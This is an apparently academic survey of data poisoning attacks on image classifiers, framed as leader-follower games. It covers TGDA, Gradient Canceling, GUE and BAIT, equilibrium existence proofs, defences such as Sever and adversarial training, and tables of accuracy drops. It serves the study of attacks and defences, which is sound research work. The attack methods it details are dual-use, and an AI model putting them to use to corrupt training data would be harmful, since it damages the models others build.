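On all three MNIST models, 3% poison lowered accuracy by less than 3 points. The drops on CIFAR-10 were slightly larger than the poison fraction ε, but at ε = 100% every drop was far below it. Lu and colleagues had hoped for damage many times larger than ε, which seems possible in simpler learning problems.

Zhao and colleagues describe how deep networks can memorise outliers and poisoned samples without getting much worse on ordinary inputs. This may help explain the small drops. An attacker can exploit this property to make the model fail on a few chosen inputs, but it makes general failure harder to cause.

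The data also limit what one can conclude. MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain tiny images in ten classes, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that TGDA required too much computation for larger datasets such as ImageNet. The attacker in these experiments was also well informed. The transfer tests suggest that an attacker who guessed the wrong architecture could do much less harm, though a good surrogate model would preserve most of the attack's effect.

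### Choosing the damaged model first

A year later, the same group presented a much stronger attack, Gradient Canceling, in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023). The attack starts from a damaged model and looks for poisoned data that would make training end at that model.

The attacker needs a target $w$ that does badly on clean data. To find one, Lu and colleagues used an existing method that changes a trained model's parameters directly, without any data. Changing the parameters of the MNIST convolutional network by 50% with this method lowered accuracy by 24.78 points, whereas TGDA had changed them by 74% and lowered accuracy by only 1.11 points. A much less accurate model therefore lay closer to the clean one than the model TGDA reached.

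If training is to stop at $w$, the gradient of the pooled loss must be zero there. Let $g_{tr}(w)$ be the average gradient over the clean data and $g_p(w)$ the average over the poison. The attacker holds $w$ fixed and moves the poisoned points to minimise

$$\tfrac12\,\big\|\,g_{tr}(w) + \varepsilon\, g_p(w)\,\big\|^2.$$

If this reaches zero, the poison exactly cancels the pull of the clean data. The attacker doesn't have to simulate any training or solve a system involving the Hessian.

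In the averaging example, the clean points contribute a total gradient of $100w$ and the three poisoned points contribute $3(w - x)$, so the gradients cancel when $103w = 3x$. For a target of $w = 0.2$, the attacker needs $x \approx 6.87$. TGDA gets stuck at $x = 0$, but Gradient Canceling can move away from it because the poisoned points do not yet cancel the clean points' gradient at $w = 0.2$. Starting from copies of clean data is therefore much less of a problem for Gradient Canceling than for TGDA.

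A target of 0.5 would require $x \approx 17.2$, which is outside the limit of 10. The attacker would need at least six points to reach it. Lu and colleagues prove that a similar threshold exists for classifiers even when the features have no limits. Take logistic regression with two classes, and write $t$ for a poisoned point's score under the target, counted as positive when it agrees with the point's label. The component of that point's gradient along $w$ is $-t/(1+e^t)$, which never falls below about −0.278. If the clean gradient has a positive component $s = w\cdot g_{tr}(w)$, the poison can cancel it only if

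$$\varepsilon \ge \tau = \frac{s}{0.278} \approx 3.6\,s.$$

Below τ, no poison can make training stop at that $w$. Least-squares regression has no such threshold if the points can lie anywhere, because a distant point can influence the fit as much as the attacker likes. For ten classes, the proven threshold is about four times lower than for two, but Lu and colleagues report the two-class value because it predicted their results better.

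The next table compares the attacks at ε = 3%. Gradient Matching is a targeted attack that Lu and colleagues adapted for the comparison. For the last column, they restricted the poisoned pixel values to the range of the clean ones.

| Data and model | TGDA | Gradient Matching | Gradient Canceling | Gradient Canceling, restricted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 2.79 | 3.33 | 22.97 | 11.28 |
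| MNIST, fully connected | 1.50 | 2.82 | 6.10 | 3.25 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.11 | 2.01 | 9.55 | 5.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5.54 | 6.01 | 13.73 | – |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 4.42 | 5.53 | 13.22 | – |

All these targets had a τ of about 1 or more, so 3% poison could not have reached them exactly, but it still moved the learner part of the way. The threshold applies to one set of parameters at a time and does not itself limit the damage. Halving all the weights of the logistic regression target leaves its accuracy the same but lowers τ from 1.15 to 0.54, and with the halved target the drop in accuracy at 3% poison rose from 22.97 to 44.11 points.

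### Was the solver or the game at fault?

Gradient Canceling follows the rules of the 2022 game. The attacker adds the same number of correctly labelled points, knows the same things, and moves before a learner who trains from scratch on the pool. By definition, a Stackelberg equilibrium does at least as much damage as any attack the rules allow, although this applies to validation loss and the experiments report accuracy. On the MNIST convolutional network, TGDA lowered accuracy by about an eighth as much as Gradient Canceling did. The drops in 2022 were therefore small mostly because the game had not been solved. Lu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in 2023, calling existing attacks "under-optimized".

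Some of the difference is because TGDA's poison had to come from one small generator, while Gradient Canceling adjusts each poison image separately and, in its unrestricted version, can use pixel values that an ordinary image file couldn't store. The restricted version is the fairer comparison, and it still did two to five times as much damage as TGDA on MNIST. But it ran for 1,000 passes and TGDA ran for 200, so part of its advantage may come from longer optimisation.

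The 2023 attack also did more damage against Sever. With the restricted pixel range, Gradient Canceling lowered accuracy by 9.66 points on logistic regression, 2.26 on the fully connected network and 4.36 on the convolutional one, even after Sever had removed the data it flagged as suspicious. All three drops are larger than TGDA's with no defence. Lu and colleagues also tested Deep Partition Aggregation, which trains many classifiers on separate parts of the data and lets them vote. On the convolutional network with 0.8% poison, it reduced the drop from 2.77 to 1.66 points. But the version they used lowered accuracy on clean data from 99.13% to 95.53%, a larger drop than the attack caused without the defence.

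### Attacks on a frozen network

Many developers no longer train an image classifier from scratch. They take a network that someone else trained on unlabelled images, freeze it, and use it to turn each picture into a list of features. They then train only a linear classifier on top. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) poisoned this last stage and assumed that the frozen network itself was trustworthy.

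This setting makes the follower's problem much easier to predict. The learner adjusts about 5,000 parameters instead of ResNet-18's 11 million, and the usual loss for a linear classifier is convex. If a neural network's irregular loss were the main obstacle for TGDA, the method should do well here.

The table gives the accuracy drops on CIFAR-10 at ε = 3%. The network had learned its features from CIFAR-10 itself in the first setting and from ImageNet in the second. The constraints keep poisoned pixels within the clean range and penalise distance from the original images.

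| Attack | CIFAR-10 features, no constraints | CIFAR-10 features, constraints | ImageNet features, no constraints | ImageNet features, constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGDA | 4.28 | 2.19 | 5.19 | 3.32 |
| Gradient Canceling | 29.54 | 2.50 | 39.35 | 4.40 |

Without constraints on the poison, TGDA did about a seventh as much damage as Gradient Canceling, even with a convex follower. However, Gradient Canceling's poisoned images had pixel values around 100 times larger than those of clean images and no recognisable content. When the poison had to resemble clean data, the two attacks did nearly equal damage. These results alone would suggest that the constraints matter more than the solver, since they removed over 90% of Gradient Canceling's damage on CIFAR-10 features.

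Lu and colleagues also improved the constrained attack by dividing it into stages. They chose a bad linear classifier, found features that would make training produce it, and then searched for pictures that had roughly those features and still resembled clean ones. With their default penalty on changes to the pictures, accuracy fell by 6.30 points on CIFAR-10 features and 21.53 on ImageNet features. Weaker penalties gave larger drops, up to 14.37 points on CIFAR-10 features.

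These attacks don't impose exactly the same constraints as the ones in the table, so part of the gain may come from a looser limit. In the ImageNet setting, about a tenth of the poisoned pictures had unusually large pixel values. But the jump from 2.50 to 6.30 points suggests that the earlier solvers also missed some of the damage possible in the constrained game. The harm is limited by how much poison the attacker may add and how natural it must look, but none of these experiments shows the most harm possible within those limits, because each measured drop only shows what one algorithm achieved.

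An average over a test set can also hide large differences between inputs. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* about attacks on chosen test images, for which researchers usually report the average success rate over random targets. They show that information from the clean model alone can separate images that are easy to poison from hard ones. The accuracy drops for indiscriminate attacks are also averages, so a loss of 5 points could fall evenly on all classes or almost entirely on one.

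These measurements are also difficult to extend to large language models. Zhao and colleagues point out that developers train these models in several stages, including pre-training, fine-tuning and preference alignment, and that an attacker could poison any stage. The experiments of 2022 and 2023 have one leader, one training run and one response. With several stages, the learner's response to poison in the first stage becomes the starting point for the next, and later clean training may undo some of the damage.

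## Does an equilibrium exist, and can it be found?

A Stackelberg equilibrium would show the most damage an attacker can do, but a game the attacker leads may not have one. Like the pessimistic leader who minimised $x^2 + y^2$, the attacker may have no best action because they can always improve slightly on any action they choose.

### A game with no best attack

Suppose the attacker picks a number $x$ between −1 and 1, and the learner responds with a $w$ between 0 and 1 that minimises

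$$f(x,w) = x^2\,(w-|x|)^2.$$

Here $w$ stands for the accuracy of the trained model, which the attacker wants to be low. When several values of $w$ are equally good for the learner, the attacker follows the pessimistic rule and plans for the largest.

If $x$ is not 0, the learner's only best response is $w = |x|$, so the attacker can bring the accuracy as close to 0 as it likes by moving $x$ towards 0. At $x = 0$, however, the learner's loss is zero whatever $w$ is, and the attacker has to plan for $w = 1$, which makes $x = 0$ its worst action. No $x$ brings the accuracy all the way to 0, so the game has no equilibrium under this rule. An optimistic attacker would count on $w = 0$ at $x = 0$, so $x = 0$ would be its best action.

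A slightly careless learner removes the problem. Suppose the learner accepts any $w$ whose loss is less than $\eta$ above the minimum. The attacker must then plan for accuracies up to

$$|x| + \frac{\sqrt{\eta}}{|x|},$$

or up to 1 if this is larger than 1. With $\eta = 0.0001$, the sum is smallest at $|x| = 0.1$, where it equals 0.2. Moving closer to 0 no longer helps. At $|x| = 0.05$ the figure rises to 0.25, because the learner's loss is flatter there and near-optimal responses can stray further from $|x|$. The game now has a best attack, although a smaller $\eta$ moves it towards the treacherous point $x = 0$.

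### The existence theorem

In *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator*, Liu, Wang and Gao prove that the game behind unlearnable examples has an equilibrium of this approximate kind. The attacker here is a data owner who changes every training image by a small amount. They assume that:

- the learner's parameters lie in a closed and bounded set, for example with every weight between $-E$ and $E$;
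- both players' losses change continuously with the images and the parameters;
- the learner may return any parameters whose training loss is less than $\eta$ above the minimum, for some fixed $\eta > 0$.

The owner's possible changes also form a closed and bounded set, since there are finitely many images and each pixel can change by only a limited amount. Let $V(x)$ be the attacker's worst-case loss over the learner's near-best responses to $x$. In the toy game, $V(x)$ is the highest accuracy among those responses.

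The proof first shows that the minimum training loss changes continuously with $x$. The loss of any fixed parameters $w$ also changes continuously, so if $w$ is a near-best response to $x$, with loss less than $\eta$ above the minimum, it remains one for every poison close enough to $x$. Any bad result the attacker risks at $x$ is therefore also a risk just beside $x$, so $V$ can't suddenly jump up at a single point. This makes $V$ lower semicontinuous, and a lower semicontinuous function always reaches its minimum on a closed and bounded set.

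Without $\eta$, the argument fails in the toy game at $x = 0$. There $w = 1$ is a best response, but it isn't one at any other $x$ nearby, so $V$ jumps from almost 0 to 1. With $\eta = 0.0001$, $w = 1$ is a near-best response for every $|x|$ up to about 0.01, and the jump at $x = 0$ disappears. The definition has to use "less than $\eta$" instead of "at most $\eta$", because a response exactly $\eta$ above the minimum could stop qualifying after an arbitrarily small change in $x$.

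Liu, Wang and Gao extend the result to a learner who uses adversarial training, and to an attacker whose payoff depends directly on accuracy. Accuracy isn't continuous, but the proof requires only that a model that ranks the right label strictly above all others still does so after a small enough change in its parameters. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) applies the same idea to games with finitely many actions, where the leader may randomise and judges each strategy by the worst of the follower's near-optimal responses.

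The existence theorem is a modest result because it doesn't provide a way to find an equilibrium or indicate how harmful the best attack is. It would hold even if the owner could not change any pixels, in which case the "best attack" would be the clean data. There may also be several equilibria, such as $x = 0.1$ and $x = -0.1$ in the toy game, although all of them give the attacker the same guarantee.

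### Turning the learner's optimum into a constraint

To search for an equilibrium, Liu, Wang and Gao use a method they call Game Unlearnable Example (GUE). A generator network takes a clean image and produces a change of at most 8/255 of the brightness range in each pixel. Let $x$ now be the generator's parameters, $w$ the learner's parameters, $f$ the training loss on the altered images and $\ell$ the attacker's loss on clean ones. GUE addresses the problem

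$$\max_{x,\,w}\ \ell(w) \quad\text{subject to}\quad q(x,w) = f(x,w) - \min_{w'} f(x,w') \le 0.$$

The gap $q$ measures how far $w$ is from the learner's optimum. It can't be negative, so the constraint forces it to be zero. The attacker formally chooses both $x$ and $w$, but $w$ must be a model that the learner could have chosen itself. Solvers of this type are called value-function methods, after the function that gives the learner's lowest loss for each $x$.

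Each round of GUE has three steps:

1. Start from the current $w$, take ten gradient steps on the training loss with the generator fixed, and call the result $w^{T}$.
2. Estimate the gap as $\hat q = f(x,w) - f(x,w^{T})$.
3. Update both sets of parameters with a step size $\beta$:

$$w \leftarrow w + \beta\big(\nabla_w \ell - \lambda\nabla_w\hat q\big), \qquad x \leftarrow x - \beta\lambda\nabla_x\hat q, \qquad \lambda = \max\!\Big(1.5 + \frac{\nabla_w\ell\cdot\nabla_w\hat q}{\|\nabla\hat q\|^2},\ 0\Big).$$

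The weight $\lambda$ grows when damaging the model would widen the gap, so each step still narrows the gap. Computing these quantities takes only first derivatives, whereas TGDA has to solve a linear system involving the Hessian.

In the averaging example, if the learner's optimum is exact, the gap is $51.5\,(w - 3x/103)^2$. At $x = 5$, the best response is $w = 0.146$. If the attacker has pushed the simulated learner up to $w = 0.2$, the gap is about 0.15 and its slope in $x$ is about −0.16, so raising $x$ narrows the gap, as does lowering $w$. The attacker damages the simulated model first, then moves the poison towards a position where training would produce that damaged model.

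GUE and the existence theorem treat ties differently. The theorem values an attack by the near-best response that is worst for the attacker. GUE maximises over $w$ too, so among responses that are equally good for the learner, it picks the one that is best for the attacker. In the toy game, it would accept $x = 0$ with $w = 0$ as a perfect attack, although a pessimistic attacker should avoid $x = 0$ above all. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the problem GUE solves has the same solution as the problem shown to have an equilibrium.

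The estimated gap $\hat q$ can be zero even when much better parameters exist, because ten gradient steps don't move $w$ if it is at a poor local minimum. The estimate may still be a fair model of a developer, whose training could get stuck in the same place.

### Why the attacker's loss needs a ceiling

The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label. This loss suits a learner, who minimises it, because it can't go below zero, but it grows without bound as $p_y$ approaches zero, which is a problem when an attacker maximises it.

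Liu, Wang and Gao replace it with a surrogate loss, which equals the logarithm of the smallest probability that the model gives to any wrong label:

$$\ell_{sur} = \log \min_{k\ne y} p_k \le -\log(K-1).$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes. With ten classes the ceiling is about −2.2, which the attacker reaches when the right label has probability zero and each of the nine wrong labels has probability 1/9. Raising the surrogate also limits the probability left for the right label. If each wrong label has probability at least 0.11, the right one has at most 0.01.

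In their tests with cross-entropy, the gradient of the attacker's loss was about a hundred times larger than with the surrogate, and it diverged. The simulated learner's training loss settled with the surrogate but never with cross-entropy, even when they clipped the gradient to a fixed length. They go too far in describing the two losses as equivalent for solving the game. A model that is certain of one particular wrong label has an enormous cross-entropy and a very low surrogate loss, so attackers using the two losses want different models.

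The divergence doesn't contradict the existence theorem, which also covers cross-entropy. The loss is bounded if every weight is bounded, but the algorithm doesn't bound the weights.

### How GUE compares with simpler noise

Liu, Wang and Gao trained ResNet-18 from scratch on fully altered training sets and tested it on clean images. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

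| Method | How it chooses the changes | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.36% | 70.59% |
| Error-minimising noise | Lowers the training loss | 10.16% | 1.90% |
| GUE | Value-function solver | 13.25% | 8.35% |
| Targeted adversarial poisoning | Uses images that fool a trained model | 20.28% | 15.40% |
| DeepConfuse | Bilevel problem with alternating updates | 22.74% | 25.73% |
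| ShortcutGen | Generator trained against a random network | 24.42% | 8.62% |

In 2022, Lu and colleagues suggested that the zero-sum reduction might be the only workable approach to unlearnable examples. GUE shows that an attacker can keep an objective separate from the learner's and still reduce a network's accuracy to nearly that of random guessing.

But error-minimising noise did better on both data sets, even though the method that produces it doesn't solve an attacker-led game. The method adjusts both the noise and the simulated learner to lower the same training loss, and it doesn't measure the damage on clean images.

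If attacks are judged by accuracy, GUE has therefore probably not found the equilibrium, which no attack within the same pixel limit could beat. A single training run can't settle this, because the theorem's guarantee is about the worst near-best response. One possible reason is the surrogate loss. Another is that the generator receives the image without its label, so it has to classify the image before it can add a signal for that class.

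The ranking of the two methods is also less certain than the table suggests. Error-minimising noise left an accuracy of 10.16% in the table, but Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, measured 16.42% with the same type of network. In tests by Lu and colleagues, the noise that minimised training loss left 19.93%. These differences between laboratories are larger than GUE's 3-point deficit on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues place GUE ahead, at 13.25%, but their GUE figures for three networks match the 2024 figures to the second decimal, so they probably copied them instead of repeating the test.

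GUE has practical advantages. It keeps the learner's accuracy low throughout training, whereas under the other attacks accuracy peaks early, and a learner with some clean validation data could stop there. An owner can also run the generator on new images without repeating the optimisation. A generator trained on 60% of CIFAR-10 still reduced accuracy to about 20% when applied to the whole training set. Changes designed against ResNet-18 left five different networks with accuracies between 12.97% and 14.68%.

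The protection fails when the learner reacts strongly enough. In adversarial training, the learner trains on the worst version of each image within a given radius. A radius of 2/255 raised accuracy against GUE only to 22.55%, but a radius of 4/255 restored it to 76.96%. GUE was designed against the best response of an ordinary learner, which does not train this way.

### Learners who don't start from scratch

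All of these results assume that training starts from random parameters. A developer may also start from a pretrained network and adjust all of its weights instead of freezing them. Li and colleagues tested this case on CIFAR-10 with networks pretrained on ImageNet. The last column shows results for their new method, BAIT.

| Learner | Clean data | Error-minimising noise | GUE | BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
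| ResNet-18 from scratch | – | 16.42% | 13.25% | 10.18% |
| Pretrained ResNet-18 | 84.10% | 61.82% | 23.17% | 14.40% |
| Pretrained ResNet-50 | 86.48% | 57.54% | 71.42% | 14.82% |

A pretrained network can already recognise objects, so it can fit the labels from the pictures and needs the noise less. When Li and colleagues replaced its layers one after another with random ones, its accuracy on clean test images fell step by step. The owner again faces a learner with several good responses, and pretraining makes the learner more likely to reach the one that helps the owner least.

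Modelling the follower more accurately, by simulating a pretrained learner, helped the owner little while the objective stayed the same. For error-minimising noise, it lowered the accuracy of the pretrained ResNet-18 only from 61.82% to 59.84%.

BAIT changes the objective. Its inner problem trains a simulated pretrained network on altered images with their correct labels. Its outer problem then adjusts the noise so that an image of one class with another class's noise gets the second class's label. For example, a cat with "truck" noise should be classified as a truck. In practice, BAIT looks only one training step ahead, so its good results can't come from accurately predicting the learner's final response. They more likely come from its objective, which makes the noise override the image.

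Even mild image compression undid most of GUE's protection here. After JPEG compression at quality 90, the pretrained ResNet-18 reached 60.94% accuracy on GUE's images but only 15.91% on BAIT's. BAIT's protection held until quality 10, where accuracy rose to 68.08%, close to the 73.95% for clean images at that quality. Other learners may find better countermeasures. *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (2026) proposes one that alters the training images adversarially. Data owners may not need to simulate a deep network, since *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) constructs unlearnable data using only linear classifiers.

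When an owner controls only part of the training set, high accuracy doesn't prove that the protection failed, because it may come entirely from other people's clean images. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) therefore compares a model trained on both clean and protected images to one trained on the clean images alone. If the two are equally accurate, the protected images didn't improve accuracy. The paper reports that its method comes closest to this result for most of the proportions of protected images it tested.

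### A learner with one best response

*A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, by Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, studies a learner who minimises the logistic loss plus a penalty $\lambda\|\beta\|^2$ on its coefficients $\beta$. The penalty makes the loss strongly convex, so every poisoned set has exactly one best response and the attacker knows what it will be. That response changes continuously with the poison, and the poisoned features lie between 0 and 1, so a best attack exists without having to allow near-best responses.

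The attacker adds a fixed number of points with preset labels and chooses only their features, aiming to maximise the loss on the clean training data. Because the learner's problem is convex, a zero-gradient condition can replace it exactly. This leaves one problem with a single decision-maker, but it is hard to solve because the condition contains a nonlinear function, the sigmoid, for every data point.

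Costa and colleagues remove these functions with an inequality. Let $s$ be a point's score, signed so that a positive value means the model favours the wrong label. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$\log(1+e^{s}) + \alpha\log\alpha + (1-\alpha)\log(1-\alpha) - \alpha s \;\ge\; 0,$$

with equality only when $\alpha = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, the probability the model gives to the wrong label. They require the sum of the left-hand sides over all points to be at most zero. No term can be negative, so every term must be zero and every $\alpha$ must have the right value. With the help of the gradient condition, they can write this requirement as a single convex constraint.

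The only non-convex parts left are products of two unknowns for each poisoned point, such as a coefficient times a scaled feature. A global solver handles these by dividing the possible values into boxes. For each box, it calculates an upper limit on the damage any attack inside could do, and discards the box if it has already found an attack elsewhere that does more. This requires finite ranges for all the unknowns, which Costa and colleagues derive from the data and the penalty. For example, with $N$ clean and poisoned points in total, the length of $\beta$ must be less than $\sqrt{N\log 2/(2\lambda)}$.

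They tested eight data sets with 214 to 4,601 observations and up to 58 features, and trained on 30% of each. For the accuracy drops, they used a fast local solver with five random starts and averaged over five splits of the data. The other columns come from one split with 5% poison and compare the highest clean training loss that any attack reached with the limit from the global solver.

| Data set | Accuracy drop, 5% poison | Accuracy drop, 20% poison | Highest loss found | Limit on the loss | Gap |
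|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 26.0 points | 26.7 points | 913.0 | 967.4 | 6.0% |
| Banknotes | 13.2 points | 28.7 points | 210.0 | 248.6 | 18.4% |
| Breast cancer biopsies | 1.4 points | 9.9 points | 45.6 | 73.8 | 62.0% |
| Stock market direction | 1.2 points | 0.3 points | 262.0 | 272.9 | 4.2% |

The 26-point drop on spam is far larger than TGDA's drops on neural networks with 3% poison, but the two settings are too different to compare directly. The spam filter had only about 1,380 training emails, and the poisoned points could combine features in ways that no real email would. The stock market model was right only 51.2% of the time before the attack, so it had little accuracy to lose.

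The global solver did not prove any attack optimal within the one-hour limit in any of its 128 runs, which covered four poison fractions and four versions of the problem on each data set. With the new formulation, the optimality gaps ranged from 4.2% to 78.3%. With the direct formulation, the solver never improved on the trivial upper bound of $N\log 2$ on the learner's total loss. This bound holds because the learner can always set $\beta = 0$, which gives each label a probability of one half and a loss of $\log 2$ per point. Measured against this bound, the gaps reached 227%.

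For the spam data, a gap of 6.0% means that no attack with the same labels and number of points could raise the clean training loss more than 6.0% above the highest value found. This limit has a small caveat because the new formulation excludes probabilities within $10^{-8}$ of 0 or 1 to avoid numerical errors. The limit also applies only to the loss, not the accuracy. The attack had already raised the average loss to about 0.66 per training email, compared with 0.69 for a filter that gives every email a probability of one half.

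A convex learner therefore makes the learner's response easy to predict, but the attacker's problem is still hard because the features it chooses multiply coefficients that depend on those same features. The same difficulty arose in earlier work on ridge regression, which also has a convex learner. According to Costa and colleagues, Guedes-Ayala and colleagues could solve only toy examples to global optimality in 2025 and used a heuristic for the rest. The least-squares game in which the learner leads is much easier to solve globally.

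## Who gains by moving first?

In a real attack, the players usually can't choose who moves first, but each may still prefer one order. That preference depends on how much their interests conflict and on what the second player can see.

### A game with two filters

Suppose a learner chooses between a loose filter, which keeps nearly all the training data, and a strict one, which discards everything far from the centre, including some clean points. The attacker chooses between extreme poison, which lies far out, and moderate poison, which lies closer in. The entries below are the learner's loss in arbitrary units. The attacker wants to maximise this loss, so the game is zero-sum.

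| | Extreme poison | Moderate poison |
|---|---|---|
| Loose filter | 5 | 2 |
| Strict filter | 1 | 3 |

The loose filter lets both moderate and extreme poison through, and extreme poison does more harm. The strict filter stops extreme poison but also discards clean points, which adds 1 to the learner's loss. Moderate poison still gets through the strict filter, and its harm adds to that loss.

Suppose the attacker moves first and the learner sees the move. The learner answers extreme poison with the strict filter and loses 1, and it answers moderate poison with the loose filter and loses 2. The attacker therefore chooses moderate poison.

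If the learner moves first and the attacker sees the filter, the attacker responds to the loose filter with extreme poison, and the learner loses 5. The attacker responds to the strict filter with moderate poison, and the learner loses 3, so the learner chooses the strict filter.

If the attacker and learner move simultaneously, one of them would always do better by switching, whichever pair of options they choose. Against extreme poison, a learner with a loose filter would switch to a strict one, and the attacker would then switch to moderate poison. The learner would then go back to the loose filter, and the attacker would return to extreme poison. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore in mixed strategies, where each player chooses at random with fixed probabilities.

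Let $p$ be the probability of the loose filter. The learner's average loss is then $5p + (1-p) = 1 + 4p$ under extreme poison and $2p + 3(1-p) = 3 - p$ under moderate poison. In equilibrium these losses must be equal, since otherwise the attacker would always use the more harmful poison. This gives $p = 0.4$ and an average loss of 2.6.

Let $q$ be the probability of extreme poison. The expected loss is $5q + 2(1-q) = 2 + 3q$ with the loose filter and $q + 3(1-q) = 3 - 2q$ with the strict filter. The two are equal at $q = 0.2$, where the expected loss is again 2.6. The actual loss can still be 5, which happens when the learner uses the loose filter and the attacker uses extreme poison, with probability $0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.08$.

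### Why moving second never hurts in a zero-sum game

The attacker's best result from leading is a max-min, and the learner's best result from leading is a min-max. For any loss $L(x, w)$ with a best choice at each stage,

$$\max_x \min_w L(x,w) \;\le\; \min_w \max_x L(x,w).$$

To see why, pick any attack $x'$ and any learner's choice $w'$. Then

$$\min_w L(x', w) \;\le\; L(x', w') \;\le\; \max_x L(x, w').$$

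The left side is at most the right side for every pair, including when the attacker picks the $x'$ that maximizes the left side and the learner picks the $w'$ that minimizes the right side. Steinhardt and colleagues used the same inequality when they swapped the maximum and minimum to bound zero-sum attacks.

In the filter game, the two sides of the minimax inequality are 2 and 3. Each player does better by moving second, because it can respond to the other's choice. The two sides are equal when some pair of fixed choices is a Nash equilibrium.

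The learner's expected loss is also the same under either order of moves if the leader may randomise and the follower sees only the probabilities. A learner can announce that it will use the loose filter 40% of the time and then draw in secret. Both kinds of poison then cause an average loss of 2.6, so the announcement doesn't help the attacker. An attacker who announces extreme poison 20% of the time likewise guarantees an average loss of 2.6. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite zero-sum game has a value that doesn't depend on the order of moves if players may randomise in this way.

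### Moving later without seeing the earlier move

Suppose the attacker posts its poison in March and the learner picks a filter in June. If the learner can't tell which kind of poison it has received, its choice can't depend on the attacker's, so the two are in effect moving simultaneously, and the average loss is 2.6.

*Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Ou and Samavi, 2019) makes this argument about a larger filter game. The attacker injects data before the learner sets the filter, but Ou and Samavi treat the choices as simultaneous because the attacker doesn't know the filter in advance and the learner doesn't know about the attack.

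The player who acts first can also be the follower in the game. If the learner has used the same strict filter for years, an attacker who knows this can choose moderate poison in March in response to the filter, even though the filter doesn't run until June. The learner then loses 3.

| What the players know when they choose | Learner's average loss |
|---|---|
| The learner sees which poison it faces | 2 |
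| Neither sees the other's choice | 2.6 |
| The attacker knows the filter | 3 |

Partial information gives results in between. Suppose the learner recognises the type of poison with probability $s$ and otherwise has to choose blindly. If the attacker keeps using extreme poison 20% of the time, the learner loses $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 2 = 1.8$ on average when it recognises the poison and 2.6 when it doesn't. The overall average is $2.6 - 0.8s$, which is 2.2 at $s = 0.5$ and falls to 2 at $s = 0.75$. Beyond that point the attacker does best by always using moderate poison, so better recognition doesn't reduce the loss further.

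In a real training run, the parameters depend on every poisoned point because training uses the whole pool, but the learner adjusts its filter only if it notices something suspicious. The attacker can therefore lead when the learner's response is its parameters, while moving simultaneously with the learner's choice of filter.

### When leading pays

In games that are not zero-sum, a player can gain by committing first. Suppose poisoning takes effort and a filter makes it unprofitable. Each cell below gives the learner's loss and then the attacker's gain.

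| | Attack | Stay away |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | 2, −1 | 1, 0 |
| No filter | 5, 3 | 0, 0 |

If both players move at once, they have to randomise here too. If the attacker attacks with probability $q$, the learner's expected loss is $1 + q$ with filtering and $5q$ without it. These are equal at $q = 0.25$, where the loss is 1.25. If the learner filters with probability $p$, the attacker's expected payoff is $3 - 4p$ from attacking and zero from staying away, which are equal at $p = 0.75$.

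A learner who moves first can install the filter where the attacker can see it. The attacker then does not attack, and the learner's loss falls from 1.25 to 1. The learner can reduce its average loss further, to 0.76, by committing to filter with probability 0.76. The attacker still does not attack, because its average payoff from attacking would be −0.04.

In general, the leader can commit to its strategy from any Nash equilibrium. The follower's equilibrium strategy is a best response to that commitment, so if the follower plays it, the leader gets its Nash payoff. The leader will commit to a different strategy only if it expects to do better.

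The argument depends on how the follower breaks ties. In this example, the learner filters with probability 0.75 in equilibrium, which leaves the attacker indifferent between attacking and staying away. The learner loses 0.75 if the attacker stays away, but $0.75 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 5 = 2.75$ if it attacks, much more than in the simultaneous game. Raising the probability to 0.76 removes the tie and adds 0.01 to the learner's loss. Such a small change can't always remove the tie, because some followers are indifferent whatever the leader does.

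The general result comes from von Stengel and Zamir's *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004), which covers finite two-player games where the leader can commit to a mixed strategy. They show that the leader's possible payoffs form an interval, which is a single number unless the game's payoffs produce special ties. This set of payoffs is at least as good as the set the same player can get from Nash equilibria of the simultaneous game, or from correlated equilibria, in which the players may coordinate through a shared random signal. When the interval has more than one point, the comparison is between whole sets, so a tie can still leave the leader with less than its best Nash payoff. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010), they study the same question for games in which each player's choices form a convex set.

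In a finite two-player game without special ties, a leader can do better than in every Nash equilibrium only by randomising. According to *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016), if the best commitment in such a game is a fixed action, that action and the follower's response already form a Nash equilibrium. This result does not apply to Stackelberg's firms, because they choose from a continuous range of outputs.

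The leader also has to stick to its choice. Once the attacker has stayed away, the learner would like to remove the filter and reduce its loss to 0, and an attacker who expected this would not be deterred. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* studies leaders who can commit only partially, by ruling out some actions and keeping a choice among the rest. If the options divide the range of actions into separate intervals, the leader's payoff lies between its simultaneous and Stackelberg payoffs. With other sets of options, the leader can end up worse off than with no commitment, with a payoff below its worst in the simultaneous game.

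The theorem compares leading with moving simultaneously, but a player may do even better by following. If the attacker in the example had to make a fixed choice that the learner could see, it would not attack, because the learner would respond to an attack by using the filter. The learner would then need no filter and would lose nothing, whereas the best it can do by leading is a loss of 0.76.

### The experiment on who acts first

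The poisoning game of Lu and colleagues is not zero-sum, so the learner might gain by moving first, and they report that it does. Their comparison used MNIST with 3% poison, and the table gives the drop in test accuracy in percentage points.

| Learner's model | Attacker as leader | Learner as leader | Reduction in the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 2.56 | 8% |
| Fully connected network | 1.50 | 1.06 | 29% |
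| Convolutional network | 1.11 | 0.47 | 58% |

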